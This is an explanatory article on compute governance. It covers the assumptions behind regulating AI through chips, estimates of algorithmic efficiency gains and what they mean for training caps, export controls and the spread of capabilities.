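# Compute governance: the assumptions it depends on

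## What is compute governance, and what has to be true for it to work?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it depends on. "Compute" means both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. A government can count the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, track where they go, ration them, or deny them to certain buyers. Chips are easier to track than software, which can be copied with little trace, because the chips behind the most capable models fill large buildings, draw as much electricity as a town and come from a handful of manufacturers.

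Lennart Heim published an early outline of compute governance in October 2021, in *Compute governance and conclusions*, the third part of a series on AI and compute. In the piece, which he labelled exploratory, he pointed to the floor space, energy and cooling water that supercomputers need, the dominance of a few cloud companies, and the small number of firms in the chip supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case at length. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and not all of them endorsed every claim in it.

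### How developers make and run a model

Making an AI model takes three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material, which for a language model is mostly text. Algorithms are the procedures that turn data into a model, including the model's design and training method. Compute is the computing power used to carry out those procedures. Skilled people have to supply and combine all three, and some writers count their talent as a fourth input.

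The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each next token. Software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating this across trillions of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides training into two stages. Pre-training is the massive first stage of next-token prediction. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding and reasoning.

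Inference means running a finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model turns a user's input into an output. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but popular services produce huge numbers of answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. Training and inference also look different to a regulator. A big training run uses thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, while a single copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, which could be almost anywhere.

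### Measuring training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The total spent to produce a model is its training compute, which for language models follows approximately from a short formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to a range of published models. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network on any given token, it counts only the active parameters.

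Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the Llama Team's reported figure. The formula also works for older models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. The training compute of a leading model therefore grew about 120-fold in the four years between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

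The same number can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed that the developer achieves in practice, and by the length of the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes both methods. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs up to about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. If a developer achieved 30% of that speed on 20,000 such chips, the size of a supercomputer that Amazon announced in 2023, a run as large as Llama's would take the whole machine about 74 days. The chips and their servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

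### The case for compute as a point of control

The argument for compute governance starts from the link between compute and capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters, a pattern described by "scaling laws". These laws predict average error better than success at any one task, which can improve suddenly. Developers have acted on them nonetheless. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months over thirteen years, growing by a factor of some 350 million. The number of operations a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference with bigger budgets and bigger clusters of chips.

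They then name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs.

Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs a big building, heavy cooling and a lot of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. However, an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what it is running, and most large ones mainly do work unrelated to AI.

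Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip running one user's job is also unavailable to the next user. Ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure, and the available ones, such as citation counts, are poor guides to what a researcher can do.

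Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated. At the time of the paper, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

The authors rate each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

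| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements, and the column for the trained model matters as much as the one for compute. If regulators could reliably find and control finished models, they could leave training alone and police harmful uses, as they do for most products. Sastry and colleagues think policing use alone would fail against the worst risks. Thieves can steal a model's parameters, or the developer may publish them, and after that nobody can find every copy. A single small deployment might also do disproportionate harm, for instance by designing a pathogen whose description then circulates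 freely. So they want some control during training, while the model still depends on a large machine.

Some writers compare compute governance with the control of nuclear material, though they admit the comparison is loose. Inspectors watch uranium and enrichment plants because uranium is scarce and the plants are hard to build. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium.

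### What governments can do with it

According to the paper, controlling compute strengthens three capacities of government: visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets to build) and enforcement (stopping those who break the rules).

- A training-compute threshold places duties on a developer once a model's training passes a set number of FLOP, as the EU's AI Act does at 10^25.
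- Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips, and of the equipment for making them, to certain countries; the United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022.
- Customer checks oblige cloud firms, which rent out chips by the hour, to establish who stands behind a large order and to report it.
- A chip register would record every advanced chip as it passes from factory to seller to data centre, so that auditors could spot diversions.
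- Caps on training would set a ceiling on the size of a run, either in law or physically, through chips that can exchange data at full speed only with a limited number of authorised others.

Sastry and colleagues also describe more drastic measures. A state could set a yearly quota on chip production, or buy most new chips and release them at a pace it judged safe. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working when a digital licence expires. Large training runs might require joint approval from several parties, similar to the locks that prevent one person from arming a nuclear weapon. They present many of these as ideas for study, and disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

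Compute governance concerns only a small part of computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They recommend exempting consumer hardware and small-scale AI work, partly to protect privacy, which assumes that the dangerous work stays on large machines.

### Premises that could overturn the conclusion

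A premise is a "crucial consideration" if taking it into account would overturn a practical conclusion. Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2007, according to the EA Forum's entry *Crucial consideration*. His 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* gives the example of a hiker with a map and compass who is working out how much water to carry and how to refine the route. The hiker then notices that the compass needle has come loose from its magnet. The amount of water no longer matters much, because the hiker may be heading in the wrong direction. More formally, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of reaching some intermediate goal.

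The choice between a threshold of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is a design detail, but whether compute governance can work at all depends on whether a dangerous model will still need a large data centre in five years.

Bostrom adds that crucial considerations often come in sequences, which he calls deliberation ladders, where one consideration points in the opposite direction from the last. Compute governance has at least one such ladder. Better algorithms let more people reach a given capability with modest hardware, which weakens the case for relying on hardware controls. But the richest developers can run the same algorithms on far bigger machines and stay ahead, so controlling those machines may still cover the most capable models. Sastry and colleagues consider both points and say that the value of this control depends on whether absolute or relative capability matters more.

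They also give three conditions that make compute governance work better, other things being equal, and name a trend that weakens each. The first is that a given level of capability takes a large amount of compute. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, lowers that amount. The second is that each unit of compute is expensive. At the rental prices they used in early 2024, a run the size of GPT-4's, which they put at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, cost about $100 million, and 10^26 FLOP would have cost about five times that. But chips improve, and a dollar buys more operations each year. The third is that anyone who uses a lot of compute has to use a large data centre, since large data centres are few, costly and easy to notice. Better methods for splitting one training run across several sites would weaken this condition.

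Those conditions concern the technology. The instruments need further things to hold about the chip industry, about what regulators can find out, and about how the targets of a restriction respond to it. Together they make nine assumptions:

1. Reaching a dangerous capability takes a great deal of compute, and will go on doing so. (Thresholds, caps on training, production quotas.)
2. Compute stays expensive enough that only a few organisations can afford that amount. (Thresholds, customer checks, caps.)
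3. The gravest dangers appear first in frontier models, those among the most capable of their day, so that control over the largest developers is worth having even after older capabilities have become cheap. (Caps, quotas, government chip reserves, export controls meant to preserve a lead.)
4. The compute spent on training a model shows, at least roughly, how capable or dangerous the model is. (Thresholds, and the reporting duties attached to them.)
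5. A large training run has to take place in a large data centre, or in a few that are closely linked. (Reporting of large clusters, customer checks, physical limits on the networking of chips.)
6. A government can keep advanced chips, and rented time on them, from those it wants to exclude. (Export controls, customer checks.)
7. Few firms, in few countries, are able to make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. (Export controls, chip registers, quotas, licences built into chips.)
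8. Regulators can find out where the chips are and what their owners use them for. (Chip registers, customer checks, thresholds, caps.)
9. The reactions that a restriction provokes, such as smuggling or the growth of a rival chip industry, do not cost more than the restriction gains. (Export controls, caps, quotas.)

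## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability, but researchers disagree about how fast. Estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold fall each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year from now. At the fastest, it would take less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of GPT-3's training compute.

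### Effective compute and how researchers measure it

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Suppose a result that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 takes 10^24 FLOP in 2026. The gain is then tenfold, and a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in 2024 terms.

A developer can use the gain to reproduce an old capability with less compute or to build a better model with the same hardware. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce an old capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains in a footnote that a technique can help with the first use but not the second. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and the post gives its author's own views.) Distillation, for example, which means training a model on a stronger model's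 outputs, reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not let a developer build a better model with its largest training run.

Researchers measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling in two ways. Some collect the training compute, release date and performance of many models, then fit an equation in which performance depends on compute and time. They attribute any improvement that compute does not explain to algorithmic progress. Others choose a level of capability and measure how much less compute later models used to reach it.

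Both methods have trouble with the data. Developers bought more compute in the same years in which they improved their methods, so a fitted equation can attribute too much of the progress to one or the other. Matching later models to earlier ones requires fewer assumptions but leaves only a few data points on each trend line. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

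### The main estimates

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Three estimates from late 2025 use newer models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) focuses on the models that achieved the most with the least compute. All four studies rely on models that other people had trained, whereas Patel and Han trained their own for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026).

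| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in training compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× (usually rounded to 3×) | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Task lengths, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
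| Patel and Han | Own runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, using methods and data from 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The 2024 study fitted an equation and originally estimated that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with a similar rate for image recognition, a halving every nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives the range as a 2- to 6-fold reduction a year, but a recalculation on updated data, reported by Epoch AI, widened it to between 1.5- and 64-fold. Parker Whitfill of MIT raised a deeper objection. The equation treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled, and correcting for their differences could move the estimate in either direction. Efficiency growth might be as much as nine times slower.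 In the Epoch AI post, a researcher who worked on the study calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, go out of date quickly because models soon score close to full marks. Ho and colleagues got round this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve, and estimated both from 1,324 scores. They then related capability C to training compute F:

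C = k log F + b

Here k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. This result depends heavily on k. The value from Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold annual fall and the value from Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold one, a difference they could not explain.

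Whitfill and colleagues used the "time horizon", a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizons doubled about every seven months. By comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they found that 1% more compute lengthens the horizon by roughly 0.45%. At that rate, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for the horizon to double every seven months. Physical training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms. Unlike the 2024 study, this estimate includes post-training, and it is based on a measure closer to useful work than a test score. But the 0.45% figure comes from only two families of models.

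The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew its best-fit line through the models that needed the least training compute for their level of capability at the time. A comment on a forum copy of the post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, discusses three bands of capability in which the compute needed fell 16- to 26-fold a year. The commenter considers such rates reasonable or slightly high for the fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high for algorithmic progress itself.

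### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of models. Ho and colleagues tracked the most capable models of each date, while MIRI tracked the most efficient ones. When Ho and colleagues switched to the models with the best methods for their date, their estimate rose from 6× to 9× a year. Efficient models also tend to be distilled from larger models or trained on text that larger models wrote. The usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute, so it understates the compute needed to produce the smaller one.

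The estimate also depends on the period measured. The 2024 study's data end in 2023, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, reasoning improved results on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though it made the models more expensive to run. A trend measured from 2023 to 2025 includes this jump. Progress may also have sped up recently, as Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time in the horizon data fell from seven months to four in 2024. By the same arithmetic, with physical compute still growing fourfold, a four-month doubling time would imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls more than 20-fold a year, which is within MIRI's range. Nobody yet knows whether the faster pace reflects a lasting change or the one-off arrival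 of a new technique.

Developers can also tune models to the benchmarks. If a model improves more on tests than on real work, estimates from test scores run too high. The Epoch AI post makes only a modest allowance for this. It guesses that the true figure, counting all training compute, is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 50×, but says the guess could change from one day to the next.

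Some evidence suggests a slower fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months, which is a three- to fourfold fall each year. They are the 2024 estimate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study of the falling price of running open-weight models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the best models do with a given amount of pre-training compute, using six benchmarks and about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of the six benchmarks, the performance ceiling fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with an error below 2%. The ceiling for mathematical reasoning kept rising. A fast, uniform fall in compute requirements should have raised the ceiling on most of the benchmarks.

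Patel and Han's experiment is the cleanest, since they controlled what went into each model. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data accounted for most of the improvement. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both reduced it by a factor of only about 15, well below the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

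The estimate of 1.57× a year is still a poor guide to the frontier. The experiment tested only pre-training, used fairly easy questions, and left out synthetic data and text written by experts. Careful data filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from poorer text. On the other hand, many changes to model design help only in large training runs, or make such runs possible at all, and an experiment of this size cannot measure their value.

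### Gains that grow with scale

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that a given improvement raises efficiency by the same amount at every size of training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the finding that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is the 2024 study's rate compounded over the period. They then tried to account for that gain one innovation at a time.

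The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to see what it contributes. They used a small transformer, the design that now underlies nearly all leading language models. Swapping a component for its older counterpart usually less than doubled the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), made training 7.9 times more efficient at that small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement. Including the likely effects of better data, better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, taken from other studies, gave a total gain of less than 100-fold.

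Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The part of the error that training can remove fell in proportion to compute^−0.067 for the LSTM and compute^−0.093 for the transformer. The ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute a transformer needs for the same error therefore grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4. In the experiments, the ratio rose from roughly 8 to 29. But the curves of error against compute for a modern transformer and one built from 2017 components were almost parallel.

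They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and broke the gain into three parts:

- The move from the LSTM to an early transformer was worth 352×.
- Rebalancing model size and data was worth 3.7×. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that put most additional compute into more parameters. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 showed that the amount of data should grow in step with the number of parameters.
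- The remaining innovations were worth 2.6×.

These gains multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000×. The switch to the transformer and the rebalancing make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both give larger gains in larger training runs. Better data, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the remaining 6.5× gap.

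The total is sensitive to its assumptions. It extrapolates across several orders of magnitude of compute from experiments that used eight older chips for three days. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, a range that includes the earlier 22,000×. The rebalancing figure also assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, but for many models nobody knows whether they did. In all these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

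Gundlach and colleagues may even understate scale dependence. Forethought's August 2026 research note, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, points out that they credit mixture-of-experts models with a constant 2× gain. Two other studies found gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP, and in both, the gain grew with compute. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the technique behind reasoning models, also works better at scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

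If gains depend on scale, no single rate of progress applies to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models with two older designs, LSTMs and ordinary transformers. The series' efficiency advantage grew by 63% a year over LSTMs but stayed at twofold over ordinary transformers.

### What an actor with little compute gains

Someone who trained only at 10^16 FLOP would have seen efficiency improve about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 1.3× a year, which is slower than chips improved. Using an earlier version of the same results, Forethought estimated that from 2017 to 2025 efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, compared with every seven months for developers whose budgets kept growing. Almost all of the slower improvement came from a single event, the invention of the transformer. Forethought concludes that a cap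 on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than a 3-fold yearly fall in the compute needed suggests.

But these budgets are far below what a small group can now afford. At 30% of its top speed, one H100 performs 10^18 operations in about an hour. Eight of them running for a month perform about 6 × 10^21, within a factor of about two of the budget at which the gain was 3,360×. A small group with a modern server can therefore already get the full benefit of most past gains. If its compute then stays fixed, it gains nothing more from the transformer's steeper curve and has to wait for new inventions or better data.

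*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest efficiency gains below the frontier, which seems to contradict this. The compute needed for modest capabilities fell by factors of up to 8,000 over the period the paper covers, while leading models advanced mainly through a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute. But 8,000 is the extreme, and it includes techniques specific to one developer or even one model. Improvements shared across the field raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, and developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability.

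A group with a small budget might therefore progress slowly in isolation, but it could progress much faster with access to a leading developer's methods, data or model outputs. A cap on hardware does not stop these from spreading.

### Whether algorithmic research itself needs compute

A limit on compute might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers need compute to run experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much they need. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the total speed of the hardware.

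Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and every model was trained on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which spreads the memory demands of training across chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

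Barnett then simulated a cap on the total operations available for an innovation's experiments and a cap on hardware. Capping operations at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

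The requirements are rising, however. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the FLOP used for each innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, and those caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

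His totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and work inside companies that publish little, so the research used more compute than they show. But researchers under a cap would save compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, and they might look for different kinds of improvement. The simulation includes neither response, so it probably overstates how many innovations a cap would have prevented.

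Scale dependence is another reason to think that research needs compute. An idea that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable in a small one, and a researcher without a large budget might drop it. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has also described many changes that looked good at small scale and then failed at large scale. The transformer took little compute to invent, but finding out how valuable it was took much larger runs.

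Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into a forecast. In their model, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Over time, algorithmic progress grows in proportion to experimental compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If human researchers are counted as a second input, halving the growth of compute still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. These delays follow from the assumption that compute is the bottleneck, which the data do not test directly.

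### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems take over the research, algorithms might improve quickly without any new chips, because better algorithms would provide more or better AI researchers, which would find still better algorithms. A widely used model of this loop centers on the return to research effort, which is 1 if doubling all the research effort to date also doubles efficiency. Progress speeds up if the return is above 1, because each round of improvement leads to a bigger one, and slows down if it is below 1. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of the return are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

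Those estimates assume that efficiency improves 3× a year. If the true rate is nearer 10×, research effort is more productive than they imply. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which extra research effort can't reproduce on fixed hardware, so it could also be less productive than they imply. The Epoch AI post concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than its author had thought, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year.

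*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the case for a hardware limit with a deliberately extreme model. In it, a better algorithm raises capability only while the developer has enough training compute to exploit it. If training compute stays fixed at T, capability cannot rise above T², however good the algorithms become. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then not have its full effect until the developer had more chips.

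The limit would be weaker if progress comes mainly from data, as it did in Patel and Han's experiment. They cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who remarked that many past improvements in training data look like work an automated researcher could do by trial and error, filtering the text differently, training a model, and comparing the results. The supply of data might become a bottleneck, for instance if AI systems need millions of worked examples of every job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

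Scale dependence does not settle the question either. Forethought's note on algorithms points out that larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, so the record at 10^18 FLOP may be a poor guide to what automated researchers would find with a fixed budget millions of times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also says that an AI system working on fixed compute might develop algorithms that use small training runs ever more effectively, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. That kind of progress would damage compute governance the most, because it would help developers whose hardware is too small for a regulator to notice.

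## What does control of large compute achieve once a capability is cheap?

Controlling large compute can keep some developers ahead of others, but it cannot keep a capability out of everyone else's reach once that capability is cheap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why by looking at how much performance developers get for the money they spend on training compute. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

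### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as a chain of two functions:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h gives the number of operations that a sum of money buys, and f_a gives the performance that those operations produce. Both improve over time, which has two effects:

- The access effect: a fixed level of performance takes less money, so more actors can reach it.
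- The performance effect: a fixed sum of money buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can go further than anyone has before.

Suppose a leading developer trains its models with 10^26 FLOP, a small one uses 10^24, and a dangerous capability takes 10^25. Algorithms then become ten times more efficient while both budgets stay the same. The table gives effective compute in terms of the original algorithms.

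| | Before | After a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the dangerous capability | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Leader's effective compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Small developer's effective compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Leader's advantage | 100× | 100× |
| Who can train a model with the capability | The leader | Both |

The leader's advantage in capability hasn't changed either. In the equation Ho and colleagues fitted, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so both developers gain k log 10 and the gap between them stays at k log 100. But the small developer can now do something dangerous that it couldn't do before. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3× to 60× a year. A tenfold gain takes about two years at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest.

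Compute governance can therefore preserve one developer's lead over another while failing to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. An export control meant to keep one country ahead can still work after the tenfold efficiency gain. A cap meant to prevent anyone from reaching the dangerous capability has to fall from just under 10^25 FLOP to just under 10^24, and by another factor of ten after every further tenfold gain, until it covers machines too small for a regulator to find.

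Whether a better model can protect against misuse of a weaker one depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, a defender with a better model may find and repair flaws before an attacker with a weaker one can use them. Biology may favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

Their basic argument assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their best methods private, so their lead may grow. But smaller actors use models that others trained, which can bring them close to the frontier without much compute of their own.

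### Whether more compute keeps buying a lead

A lead in compute is useful only while extra compute makes models better at something that matters. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A developer with a hundred times more compute has almost nothing to gain there, so everyone else catches up. Some dangers might have a similar limit, since a better model adds little to the threat if an existing one can already guide a novice through every step of an attack.

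General-purpose models have not reached such a ceiling. Epoch AI tracks them with its Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, where developers have the most compute. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether companies with a tenth of the frontier developers' compute could make up the difference. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Better algorithms probably don't close such a gap, because testing new ideas takes compute and the richest companies can also pay for the best researchers. Copying other companies' ideas probably doesn't close it either, since the richer companies copy too. Even a company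 that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The essay concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, but stresses that the evidence is limited. The best models are not always the ones with the most training compute, as a comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 illustrates.

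### Whether leaders use their lead for defence

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define the "critical period" as the time between a leader first reaching a capability and many others reproducing it. This period helps only if the leader looks for dangers in its own models, warns others, and gives someone the means to build defences. Developers may also miss a danger until a model is in wide use.

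In cybersecurity, the danger appeared first at companies with a great deal of compute, as Pilz and colleagues had predicted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen benchmarks and finds that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

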